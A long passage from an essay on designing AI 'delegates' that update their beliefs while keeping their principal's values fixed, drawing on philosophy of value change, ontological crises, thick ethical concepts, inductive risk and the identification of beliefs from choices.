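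Much of Allport's evidence is stories like these, though he also cites experiments. In one, W. C. Olson put collodion, a sticky liquid, on rats' ears to make them scratch. A month after the experiment began, the ears showed no irritation under a microscope, but the rats still made far more cleaning movements than untreated ones.

But a scratching habit is not much like a value. The psychologist William McDougall asked why, if means can become motives, people don't develop a passion for walking or getting dressed, which they do all the time. Allport replied that a skill motivates people only while they are still mastering it, and that nobody ever finishes mastering art, science or love.

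The distinction between terminal and instrumental values still holds when a value changes from one to the other. The banker's longing for the sea is now terminal, even if it once was not. But a delegate whose values stay fixed for years may stop resembling its principal. Suppose a designer builds the mother's delegate in the week after the birth, and it records child care as a way to avoid gossip and prosecution. If it later learns that the neighbours have moved away and the law would let her give up the child, it will vote to give him up, although by then she would be horrified. It could learn that she loves her son, but the rule against changing its values would stop it from valuing him for his own sake.

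It can also be difficult to tell a new end from a mistake. Greenberg uses the term "value trap" for the case of someone who goes into finance because he associates money with autonomy, works extremely hard for 30 years and then realises he has given his autonomy up. Allport describes a rich businessman who ruins his health to carry out his plans. Allport thinks that what began as a means has become the man's ruling motive. The two men might behave identically for decades, but a facts-only delegate should tell the first to leave his job and let the second carry on.

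### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Facts may change what people want for its own sake. The philosopher Richard Brandt argued this in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), where he described a procedure called cognitive psychotherapy. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the person repeatedly brings relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at appropriate times. Nobody may influence her through prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments or artificial relaxation. Brandt called a desire intrinsic if it would persist when she put its probable consequences out of mind, and irrational if vivid awareness of the facts would eliminate it.

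A man whose parents punished him for playing might now dislike all forms of relaxation, even though he doesn't expect anyone to punish him today. On Brandt's theory, his aversion might still fade if he kept reminding himself that the punishment came from his parents' peculiar ideas and has no general connection with play.

If Brandt is right, "update the facts, freeze the values" does not describe how real people learn. Learning facts can cause a person's terminal values to change, even if she never hears a moral argument. The expected utility formula represents credences and utilities separately, but in a person's mind a change in one may cause a change in the other.

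It is uncertain how often this happens. Brandt relied on clinical research, but Sennett notes that many of the therapies combined information with relaxation or hypnosis, so their success does not show that information would work alone. Brandt also accepted that people may learn some desires so firmly in childhood that no facts can remove them, and by his definition those desires are rational. Sennett objects that an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his job, family and friends would then have a rational desire to drink.

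Brandt tried to limit his theory to desires that repeated reflection would actually weaken, rather than any it might conceivably weaken. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, replies that the distinction is not real, because both are claims about what would happen in circumstances that have not occurred. A designer trying to predict how cognitive psychotherapy would affect a principal would face the same difficulty.

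Sennett's most useful point for designing delegates is that drugs and conditioning also change desires. Vivid facts may work like a drug, by disrupting the process that normally maintains a desire, in which case the designer has good reason to ignore their effect. But if a desire fades because the person sees that it was a mistake, a delegate that keeps it preserves her mistake. Sennett argues that the psychological findings don't settle which account is correct, and it is hard to see how they could, since both predict that the desire will go away.

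### What a delegate can do that a person cannot

One could reply that a delegate does not have to work like a person, because a designer can store its credences and utility function separately.

She must also consider what happens if the delegate can rewrite itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) compares agents by how they evaluate a future in which their utility function has changed. A "hedonistic" agent uses its future utility function, so it has an incentive to adopt values that are easy to satisfy. Other agents use their current one, and would decline a modification that made them indifferent to overdose deaths because they would count the extra deaths as a loss.

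This separation makes the delegate less faithful in one respect. Delegate D voted against the supervised drug-use site because its principal thinks assisting drug use is wrong in itself. Suppose the principal spends a month visiting an overdose ward and no longer thinks so afterwards, although nobody has discussed ethics with him. His delegate learns every fact he learned by studying the ward's records, and still votes no. It faithfully represents the principal as he was when he appointed it, whereas an ideal-adviser theory would consult him as he became after learning those facts.

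A designer could predict such changes and build them into the delegate. But then she would have to decide which effects of learning to include, and the delegate would no longer follow the facts-only rule.

Keeping the utility function fixed is also not enough if the delegate stops believing in the things the function refers to. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents the value a person places on a course of events as a sum over its features, with the amount of each feature multiplied by how good it is. The features come from the person's own ontology, her inventory of the kinds of things that exist. If she cares about souls, "soul" is one of the features, and a delegate may learn enough to conclude that souls don't exist.

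### De Blanc's corridor

De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) named this problem an ontological crisis. An agent's utility function scores states of the world as the agent's model describes them. If the agent adopts a better model, the old scores may no longer apply to anything. For example, an agent that knows classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it no longer knows how to compute its score.

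In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the fourth cell scores 1 and the others 0. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc's method looks for a map from the new cells to the old ones, and another map back, that make each model as good as possible at simulating the other. The agent should be able to translate its position into the old model, predict there what a step to the left would do, translate the result back, and get close to what the new model predicts. The two models should also agree about what it would see. The maps can be uncertain, so a new cell may correspond to several old ones with different probabilities. Its new score is the average of their scores:

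u_new(c) = Σ φ(d | c) × u_old(d)

Here c is a new cell, d is an old cell, and φ(d | c) is the probability that the map assigns to d when the agent is in c. A computer search for the best maps produced the matches in the second column below. The last two columns show the results of applying the formula to de Blanc's goal and to the goal of standing in the second cell.

| New cell | Matching old cell | Score if the goal was the right end | Score if the goal was the second cell |
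|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. With the other goal, it values the middle cell half as much as the second one. That value follows from a resemblance between two maps of a corridor, not from a judgment anyone made.

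Even the original goal is ambiguous. De Blanc mentions a less plausible answer, that the agent should stop one step before the right end because the corridor is longer than it thought. In the old model, the fourth cell was both the right end and three steps from the left end, but in the new model those are different cells. If the designer wanted the agent by the far door, it should go to the fifth cell, but if she wanted it three steps from the entrance, it should go to the fourth. Her utility function did not distinguish between these goals because they were the same cell in a four-cell corridor.

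De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models.

### Gods and selves

In *Ontological crisis in humans*, Wei Dai (2012) asks whether people face the same problem. Dai imagines a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house and models the world as everyday objects. A prankster replaces this world-model with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function takes coins and furniture as inputs, so it crashes when it receives particles instead.

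Dai thinks human values have a similar structure. In people's everyday model of the world, the self, other people and inanimate matter are basic, and pain is something like a label attached to a person. People can learn physics without their values breaking down because they keep applying those values to the everyday model and use physics only to improve some predictions. Dai doubts that this would work in a future where people have vast numbers of copies or merge into group minds. There might be no principled way to translate human values into a more accurate model, which could make nihilism a reasonable response.

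Some commenters were less worried. One had no difficulty eating apples after learning that they are made of atoms. Another pointed out that learning something isn't real is much worse than learning it isn't fundamental. An apple made of atoms is still an apple, so a person who values apples can keep valuing them.

LessWrong's wiki page *Ontological crisis* uses loss of faith in God as a clear human example of the problem. Dai doubts that this crisis is severe, because a world of people and matter is just the believer's world with the number of gods set to zero.

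That is a fair description of the change in the model, but the effect on a delegate can still be drastic. Suppose a woman's highest end is to obey God, and her other values only break ties. If her delegate becomes certain that God does not exist, every action ties on obedience, so the delegate votes only on values that she may almost never have acted on alone. If it is only 99 percent certain, its votes may not change at all, because even a 1 percent chance of obeying God outranks everything else. If obedience instead had a finite weight, say 100 times that of kindness, a 1 percent chance of obeying God would count only as much as kindness.

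A person who values the survival of her self raises a subtler problem. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that there is no deep further fact about whether some future person is you, only connections such as memory and character, which come in degrees and could link you to two future people at once. If her delegate accepts this, it might conclude that the self she wanted to preserve does not exist. Or it might value the connections instead, either as much as she valued her self or only in proportion to their strength. If it valued them in proportion to their strength, it would care less about her distant future than she does.

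Parfit found his conclusion liberating. He became less concerned about his own death and more concerned about other people. Someone else could accept his whole argument and still fear death as much as ever, because they think psychological connections are all that survival ever involved. The two would agree about what a person is but not about how much survival matters. It is also debatable whether a facts-only delegate should accept Parfit's account, since it rests largely on philosophical argument.

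### Drop the value, translate it or ask

When a value loses its object, a delegate can drop the value, map it to the nearest successor or ask its principal.

Dropping the value gives more influence to whatever values remain. Suppose the believer's delegate has to vote on whether shops may open on Sundays. Without obedience to God, it would have to decide based on her views about convenience and days off. If she had no such views, it would be indifferent, and other delegates could get its vote in exchange for almost nothing. She might reasonably feel that she had lost her representation because of a finding about theology.

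Mapping the value to its nearest successor would preserve more of what she cared about, but someone has to decide what counts as near. The delegate could obey the commandments she grew up with, serve her congregation, or do what a perfectly good being would have commanded. A method like de Blanc's, which matches models by what the agent can do and see, would probably favour keeping the rituals, since they look much the same whether or not God exists, but she might consider rituals without God the most pointless option. Any measure of nearness requires a value judgment about which features of her old value matter more.

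Asking her would be best in a case like the corridor, where the delegate only needs to know which cell she meant. But the believer still believes, so if the delegate asks what she would want if there were no God, she may refuse to consider it, or say that nothing would matter then, which expresses her faith more than it tells the delegate what to do about shop hours. If the delegate convinces her first, she will answer as someone who has lost her faith, and her other values may have changed too. The delegate would then be relying on full reflection.

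The timing of instructions could also matter. A commenter on Dai's post described being depressed for about two weeks after they stopped believing that the universe has meaning, then loving life more than before. A delegate that asked the commenter for instructions during those two weeks might have received very different ones than if it had asked a few months later.

A designer can avoid some of these problems by asking the principal in advance. The believer could say how much weight her delegate should give to obedience if God exists and to her congregation if not. Her utility function would then cover both possibilities, and learning which was true would be an ordinary facts-only update. But nobody can anticipate every discovery. Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) observes that in the usual examples it seems fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis, and describes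 a case where the author does not know. If a principal cannot say what she would want, her designer has to choose a default, and two designers who agreed on all the facts could choose different defaults.

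## Factual terms that contain value judgments

Even if a designer knows exactly what a principal values, the facts-only rule can fail because the questions she sends to the experts are not purely factual. Someone's answer to whether a prison is cruel, a fetus is a person or a chemical is safe may depend on their values, even though all three questions sound factual.

### Hume's gap and the claim the rule needs

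Hume noticed that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Philosophers usually take him to mean that no "ought" follows from facts alone. If a drug kills one patient in a thousand, it doesn't follow that doctors ought not to prescribe it, unless we add a premise about which risks are worth taking.

This gap between "is" and "ought" supports the facts-only rule, since it means that a delegate can accept any finding without contradicting its values. But the rule also requires that people can state facts and values separately. Otherwise the designer can't word her questions to keep the experts' values out of the answers. Someone could accept Hume's gap, and so agree that no neutral description of a prison implies that it is cruel, but still think that nobody can divide the word "cruel" into a neutral description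 and a condemnation. In her view, experts who reported that a prison was cruel would be judging it as well as describing it.

Some philosophers deny that there is a gap between descriptive claims and value judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Philippa Foot argued that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by indicating lack of respect must accept that it is rude, and that to call it rude is to condemn it. Critics reply that, by the same reasoning, anyone who accepted that an act was an overt sexual display would have to call it lewd and so condemn it, yet many people see nothing wrong with such displays. Love (2018), in *The Argument from Disagreement to Moral Skepticism*, argues that enough descriptive claims, such as that God exists, made us, loves us and has commanded something, can together support an "ought". But his list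 includes the claim that God's character is the ground of goodness, which is already a claim about what is good. If Foot or Love were right, some findings would require a delegate to change its values, and a rule that kept them fixed would make it inconsistent.

### Thick concepts

"Good" and "wrong" evaluate an act but barely describe it. A thick concept, such as cruelty, seems to do both. Bernard Williams introduced the term in 1985, with examples such as treachery, brutality and courage. He thought that the world guides our use of these words, since not every bad act is treachery, and that they also guide action, since we often have reason not to do something if it would be treachery.

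John McDowell argues that nobody can split such words. If "cruel" were a neutral description with a condemnation added, a person could learn from the description alone which acts are cruel, without knowing why anyone objects to them. McDowell thinks nobody could do this. An outsider who saw no point in a community's admiration for some virtue might memorise every act its members had praised, but she would not know what they would say about a new act. He concludes that no neutral description covers exactly the same acts as the word. He thought the outsider had to try to make sense of the admiration, but didn't have to share it.

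Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, tests whether "causing deep suffering" is the neutral part of "cruel". Before anaesthesia, every operation caused great pain, but surgeons were not normally cruel. Conversely, someone who debauches a young person to ruin a great talent may be extremely cruel without causing any obvious pain. Putnam adds that "suffering" and "deep" are not neutral words either. He calls this mixture the entanglement of fact and value.

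Putnam denies that everything outside ethics belongs to a single category of pure fact, though he accepts that people can usefully distinguish ethical judgments from others, just as they can distinguish chemical judgments from those outside chemistry. He also counts simplicity and coherence as values, because scientists rely on them to choose between theories. These values pose little problem for the rule, since delegates can agree to prefer simple theories even if they agree about nothing in ethics. Words like "cruel" are a bigger problem, because delegates may apply them differently for moral reasons.

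### Separating description from evaluation

R. M. Hare thought people could accept the description in such a word without the condemnation. In his example, a boy spits in another boy's face in class and the other boy hits him. The teacher says that hitting him was rude, and the boy who did it later grins and tells his opponent that he grants it was. Hare took this to show that the boy accepted the description without thinking any worse of the act. Putnam replies that the boy may have thought that rudeness is bad but that his opponent deserved it. Simon Blackburn thinks there are only "loaded words", descriptive words that people also commonly use to convey an attitude. If Blackburn is right, a designer could simply ask the experts to leave out the attitude.

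*From thick to thin* (Elstein and Hurka, 2009) gives a stronger reply, because it accepts that nobody can tell which acts an important thick word covers without making some evaluations. It argues that the word can still consist of only a description and an evaluation, if the description is incomplete. On its analysis, to call a distribution just is to say that it is good because of some feature of how it divides things up, without saying which feature. An egalitarian thinks the feature is equality, and someone else thinks it is reward in proportion to merit. So, as McDowell said, an outsider has to learn what each of them values before she can predict what they will call just.

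Elstein and Hurka analyse one sense of "selfish" as meaning that an act is wrong because of some feature of how it favours the agent's happiness over other people's. The analysis doesn't specify the feature, so a designer could apply it almost directly by having the experts report how much each person gains and the delegates supply the feature. If a man takes 10 units of happiness for himself when he could have given 11 to others, a strictly impartial delegate will call him selfish, but a delegate whose principal thinks people may favour themselves to some extent will not. The second delegate may still object if the others would have gained 1,000.

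Elstein and Hurka set out to answer only one argument, and it is still very hard to say in neutral terms what all cruel acts have in common. But a designer needs only a description of the options that the delegates are voting on, not a definition of cruelty. Most philosophers accept that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If that is right, a full enough account of what the guards do includes everything that bears on whether the prison is cruel. The experts could supply this account, and each delegate could decide whether to call what it describes cruel. The delegate would then have to recognise cruelty as its principal does, and that ability is much harder to build than a table of weights.

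### Persons and humans

Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, describes "covertly moral" concepts, which people use to mark who matters morally. Unlike thick words, which sound evaluative, these concepts sound factual. His main examples are "person" and "human".

Smyth argues that people's moral views usually affect what they are willing to call a person, so in the abortion debate, an argument about the definition of "person" is mostly an argument about how to treat the fetus. If Smyth is right, the two sides would struggle to settle the debate by first agreeing on a definition and then checking whether a fetus meets it, even though both seem to agree that it is seriously wrong to kill a person.

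A delegate told to "update on whether a fetus is a person" has therefore been given a moral question rather than a factual one. If the experts answered yes, many delegates would have to vote against abortion because of the experts' moral views. The experts could instead report when a fetus can feel pain and when it could survive outside the womb. These answers might change the vote of a delegate whose principal thinks personhood begins with the capacity for pain, but would not change the vote of one whose principal thinks it begins at conception.

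A post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, treats the question as metaphysical rather than moral, one on which people can differ even if they agree about all the empirical facts. It may be metaphysical for a principal who thinks that a person is whatever has a soul. But the designer still can't send the question to a panel of doctors, because no examination would answer it.

"Human" can also contain a value judgment, even though biologists can say which animals belong to our species. Smyth points out that people who have denied the humanity of others were often not talking about biology. The twelfth-century French abbot Peter the Venerable wrote that he doubted whether a Jew could be human. He was addressing Jews directly, so he can't have thought they lacked the intelligence to understand him. He was condemning them for denying that Jesus was the Son of God, and he was right that they denied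 it. A facts-only delegate for Peter could learn all of modern biology and still vote as he would have.

One text can't show that everyone who has called a group subhuman meant what Peter meant. Some bigots have also made false claims about a group's intelligence, which a delegate could correct. The designer therefore has to ask what each principal means by the word before deciding whether it raises a factual question for the experts.

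### How much evidence is enough

Values can also affect the answer to a question that contains no moral words. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should want far better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. Carl Hempel later used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

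Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus, which a doctor wants to give to children and a vet wants to give to pet monkeys.

Let p be the probability that the batch is safe, A the cost of wrongly accepting that it is safe, and R the cost of wrongly rejecting it. The expected cost of accepting is (1 − p) × A and the expected cost of rejecting is p × R, so accepting is better when

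p > A / (A + R)

Suppose that wrongly rejecting the batch does 1 unit of harm in both cases, while wrongly accepting it does 99 units for the children and 9 for the monkeys. The doctor should then accept the batch only if it is more than 99 percent likely to be safe, and the vet only if it is more than 90 percent likely. If the tests show that the batch is 95 percent likely to be safe, the vet should use it and the doctor should not. A scientist who told them only that the batch was safe, or only that it was not, would mislead one of them.

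Jeffrey's proposal fits the facts-only rule very well, because delegates work with credences and never need anyone to accept a hypothesis for them.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95 percent, and so has again decided that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he conceded that this was a serious difficulty and that his account is nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks don't print a probability next to each law. In the vaccine example, Rudner's point makes little practical difference, because the doctor and the vet would make the same decisions if the true figure were 93 or 97 percent. It would matter much more if the estimate were close to one of the thresholds.

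### Rat livers

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, makes the more serious objection that scientists take inductive risks long before they have a probability to report. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a pollutant, for two years and then looked for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the results. Pathologists have classified the slides of the female rats' livers at least three times, with different results. In 1990, seven pathologists re-examined the slides at the paper industry's request and disagreed so often that they settled the classifications by majority vote. Maine relaxed its regulations based on their findings.

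A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will make dioxin look safer than it is and may expose the public to more of it, while one who calls them all cancers may burden industry with unnecessary rules. The usual remedy is to hide which rats received which dose, but it didn't work here because most of the borderline growths were in rats on the two higher doses, whose livers showed other damage that pathologists could recognise.

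The scientists then had to choose a model. At the lowest dose, the rats did not have significantly more tumours than rats given no dioxin. A toxicologist who assumes that every poison has a harmless dose might conclude that this dose was harmless. Another might assume that the risk shrinks with the dose but never reaches zero, and point out that a study with 50 rats at each dose can't detect a one percent increase in cancer. Douglas thinks both readings are plausible and that scientists should consider the consequences of error when choosing between them. She does not think that values are evidence, or that scientists may see a tumour because they want to.

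That may be good advice for a scientist working for one agency with one set of aims, but it would distort a negotiation among delegates. Suppose 20 rats clearly have cancer and 10 more are borderline, each with a 50 percent chance of having it. The best estimate is that 25 rats have cancer, but a cautious pathologist might report 30. A delegate that cares a lot about cancer would then give extra weight to a number that had already been raised out of caution about cancer. A delegate that cares more about factory jobs would have to vote using a number that reflected somebody else's caution.

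The pathologist should instead report the 20 clear cases, the 10 borderline ones with their chances, and the results under each model. This extends Jeffrey's proposal to the earlier choices, but it soon becomes impractical, because ten choices with two options each would give 1,024 versions of the results. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, adds that scientists often don't know how likely an error is. Studies of causes of death, for example, may rely on death certificates, which are particularly unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows the error rates well. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

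Delegates that share one set of credences will therefore also share some of the value judgments behind those credences. If the principals agree on a method in advance, as those in the drug-site example could, they should also agree on how to treat borderline cases and which models to use, though they can't agree in advance on choices that nobody notices.

### Replacing the word "harm"

When a question contains a contested word, the designer can replace that word with things the experts can measure. Suppose a parliament has to decide whether a religious community may take its children out of school at 14. One delegate says that this harms the children and another says it doesn't. Asking whether it harms them would let the experts settle the vote, so the designer asks what happens to the children later. She could ask about outcomes such as their earnings, their health, how many become depressed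 and how many wish they had stayed in school.

The experts might find that children who leave at 14 earn 30 percent less as adults but are no more likely to be depressed, and that one in five wishes they had stayed. If the first delegate objected only because its principal expected the children to become depressed, it should now withdraw the objection. If the second delegate believed that hardly any of the children regretted leaving, and its principal cares about regret, it may change its vote too. The delegates may still disagree, for example because one principal thinks a person loses something by never having the chance to be a doctor, even if she never wanted to be one. But they no longer need to agree on whether to call this harm, because they can see what they disagree about.

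The list will probably miss some of what people mean by "harm". In Putnam's example of the ruined talent, a girl who could have been a great violinist is perfectly cheerful on the farm. If the designer had asked only about pain and depression, she would have missed this harm. The list can also include too much. Members of the community might see lower earnings as a benefit, because they think money corrupts people.

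The designer can deal with much of this by letting every principal add measures to the list, since a delegate can ignore any that its principal doesn't care about. But the principals have to think of the measures in advance. Putnam agrees with the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch that a person can always improve her understanding of a concept like cruelty. Someone might meet a former pupil, hear about a kind of loneliness she had never considered, and decide that it was a harm too. A delegate that works from a fixed list would not count this loneliness, even if the experts described it.

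The designer must also say what the children's outcomes should be compared with. Children who leave school might be worse off than if they had stayed, but better off than if the community had broken up because it couldn't keep its young people. The experts can estimate both differences, but they can't say which one determines whether leaving school is harmful.

Replacing the word "person" helps much less. The delegates might accept every measurement anyone could make of a fetus and still disagree completely about abortion, though the designer would at least know that more biological facts wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

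The hardest cases arise when a principal rejects every replacement. Suppose she opposes the community's request because she thinks it indoctrinates its children. The designer offers to count the hours of religious teaching, the outside books in each home and the children who can explain what other people believe. The principal says that neither good nor bad results on all three would show whether a school indoctrinates children, but she can't say what else to measure. If the designer keeps the word "indoctrinates", the experts will apply it according to their own values. If the designer drops it, the delegate will no longer represent what its principal cares about most. The designer could instead give the delegate a full description of how the community teaches its children and let it decide whether this is indoctrination. That would work only if the delegate had learned to use the word as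 its principal does, which would be difficult to check because she can't explain how she uses it.

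## Building a delegate from a real person

Even if a principal's beliefs and values are distinct, and the designer has worded every factual question neutrally, she still has to infer what he believes and what he values from his words and actions alone. She can't do this by working backwards from his choices, because very different combinations of beliefs and values can lead to exactly the same choices.

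### Two readings of the same choices

Marta sits on a village council that is stocking emergency supplies. Next year will bring either a flood or a drought. A flood crate is useful only in a flood, and a drought crate only in a drought. Marta will swap one flood crate for more than two drought crates, but not for fewer than two.

Marta may think that a flood and a drought are equally likely, and that a flood crate does twice as much good when people need it. Her credences are then (1/2, 1/2) and her stakes, the good that a crate does in each state, are (2, 1). A flood crate is worth 1/2 × 2 = 1 to her and a drought crate 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. Or she may think that a flood is twice as likely as a drought, and that the crates do equal good when needed. Her credences are then (2/3, 1/3) and her stakes (1, 1), so the crates are worth 2/3 and 1/3. Either way, a flood crate is worth two drought crates.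 Watching her choose between more combinations of crates would not show which view she holds, because her choices depend only on each credence multiplied by the matching stake.

The same trick works for any credences, as long as none of them is zero. To replace one set with another without changing a single choice, adjust the utility in each state s by the ratio of the old credence to the new one:

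u_new(s) = u_old(s) × p_old(s) / p_new(s)

For Marta, this turns stakes of (2, 1) into (1.5, 1.5), which is the same as (1, 1) because only the ratio matters.

A delegate that only had to copy Marta's votes could use either reading. But the facts-only rule replaces her credences and keeps her utilities, so the delegate needs the right utilities. Suppose hydrologists find that the probability of a flood is only 0.1.

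| | Credences (1/2, 1/2), stakes (2, 1) | Credences (2/3, 1/3), stakes (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flood crates worth one drought crate, before the finding | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of a flood crate after the finding | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| Value of a drought crate after the finding | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Flood crates worth one drought crate, after the finding | 4.5 | 9 |

If the council can now buy either six flood crates or one drought crate, a delegate built on the first reading votes for the flood crates, by 1.2 to 0.9. One built on the second votes for the drought crate, by 0.9 to 0.6, even though both delegates would have matched every vote Marta ever cast.

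### The wife's insurance

Economists call this the identification problem. It arises whenever utility may be state-dependent, meaning that the same thing may be worth more to a person in some states than in others. Robert Aumann raised it in letters to Leonard Savage, whose theory derived a person's probabilities from her choices between bets. That method works only if a prize is worth the same to her whatever happens. Savage admitted the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

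*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) adapts the example from those letters. A man is paralysed, and his wife privately thinks he has a 10 percent chance of recovering within a year. She wants money mainly for a future in which they can enjoy it together, so she values a dollar 81 times as much if he recovers. An insurer offers her a policy that pays $100,000 if he does not recover, and she will pay at most $10,000 for it. At that price, her expected loss of utility if he recovers (0.1 × 81 × 10,000 = 81,000) equals her expected gain from the net $90,000 if he does not (0.9 × 1 × 90,000 = 81,000). An economist who assumed that she valued money equally in both cases would wrongly conclude that she was 90 percent sure of his recovery.

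*Belief identification by proxy* (2023) points out that the economist's mistake is harmless for predicting which policies she will buy. In a delegate, the same mistake would do harm. Suppose the delegate learns that the husband has received a new drug and now has a 70 percent chance of recovering. This is wonderful news if read correctly, and the most she should pay for the policy falls to about $530. But a delegate that used the economist's reading would think her confidence had dropped from 90 percent to 70 percent, and would offer up to $30,000.

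The designer could ask the wife how likely she thinks a recovery is. Economists often pay people for accurate answers to such questions, but here payment would encourage her to misreport. Tsakas calculates that under a standard payment scheme she would do best by reporting 90 percent, because that earns her the most money in the case where she wants money. Without payment she might tell the truth, but a principal who knows that her delegate will vote based on her answers has other reasons to slant them.

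Assuming equal stakes is reasonable only when the person doesn't care which state comes about, as may be true of someone betting on a stranger's coin toss. The principals in a moral negotiation are there because they care how things turn out, so the assumption is a poor one for them.

### Questions that break the tie

Tsakas reviews several kinds of extra evidence that decision theorists have proposed. Edi Karni and his co-authors asked people to choose as if certain probabilities were correct. A designer could ask Marta how many flood crates she would want in exchange for a drought crate if the chance of a flood were exactly one in ten. An answer of 4.5 would indicate stakes of (2, 1), and an answer of 9 would indicate stakes of (1, 1). *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) proves a related result about what a person would choose if she knew that some event had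 happened. If these hypothetical choices are consistent with each other in the right way, they yield both a set of probabilities and a state-dependent utility function.

Jacques Drèze instead considered people who can affect which state comes about. Even if the designer knew Marta's credences, her choices between crates would show how much good she thinks a crate does in a flood, but not how bad she thinks the flood itself would be. Her delegate would need to know this to vote on a dam that makes floods less likely. What she would give up to prevent a flood is evidence of how bad she thinks it would be, but only while the flood can still be prevented.

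Tsakas's own solution is to ask about a proxy, something in which the person has no further stake. Suppose the husband is in a drug trial and has an even chance of receiving a placebo. The designer asks his wife how likely it is that he received the placebo if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which pill he took, so she has no reason to distort her answers, even when she is paid for them.

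Say she answers 12.5 percent and 75 percent. If q is her overall probability that he recovers, the two cases must average out to the known 50 percent chance of a placebo:

0.125 × q + 0.75 × (1 − q) = 0.5

This gives q = 0.4. The probability that he both took the placebo and recovers is 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.05. Dividing by the 0.5 probability of a placebo gives 0.1, so she believes he has a 10 percent chance of recovering without the drug. We can then infer the factor of 81 from her insurance choices.

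The method doesn't need a real trial. Tsakas suggests telling the wife that a doctor has predicted a recovery, but that there is an even chance the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are unrelated to the outcome. She must then reason correctly about conditional probabilities, which many people find hard. Tsakas suggests correcting for bad reasoners with further data on how they update. A designer would also need a suitable proxy for every contested belief.

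### When the principal makes mistakes

So far, Marta and the wife have been perfectly rational. Real people forget things, give in to temptation and plan badly, so a designer must also separate what a person wants from how well she pursues it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no amount of observation alone can separate the two.

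They describe a person as a reward function paired with a planner. The reward function measures how good each action is for her in each situation, and the planner turns a reward function into behaviour, including her biases and errors. They suppose that an observer knows what she would do in every possible situation. Even then, any reward function fits her behaviour, because some planner would turn it into exactly those actions.

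When many explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and argue that this preference doesn't help, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and just acts as she does. In another, she always wants to do whatever she is doing at that moment, and always succeeds. Her real biases are complicated, so a sensible description of her takes a longer program than either of these.

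Marta's choices also fit an explanation in which she wants the exact opposite of what she seems to want. She may want the village to be well supplied and choose fairly sensibly, or she may want it to suffer and always pick the action that is worst by her own standards. Written as programs, the two explanations are about equally long, because a programmer can turn one into the other just by reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back.

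The argument about simplicity is not fully rigorous, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible description is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only that it holds for reasonable languages. The argument also doesn't imply that we can't work out what people value. Friends often agree that someone has made a mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that humans share "normative assumptions", which they bring to their observations rather than derive from them.

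A designer needs such assumptions too. Talking to Marta doesn't avoid this, because her words are also behaviour, and the designer has to assume that she usually means what she says. That is much safer than assuming she is secretly trying to ruin the village. But real cases depend on less obvious assumptions. Two designers who disagree about how often people reason badly would build different delegates for the principal who accepted all the figures about the drug-use site and still opposed it.

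### Asking what someone would want if she were wrong

The most practical of these methods is counterfactual elicitation, which means asking a person what she would prefer if one of her beliefs were false. Ruth, who supports the death penalty because she thinks it deters murderers, could say whether she would still support it if it deterred nobody. This is easier than the usual test for terminal values, in which she has to set aside every consequence at once. The designer still has to guess which beliefs to ask about, and Ruth's support may depend on several.

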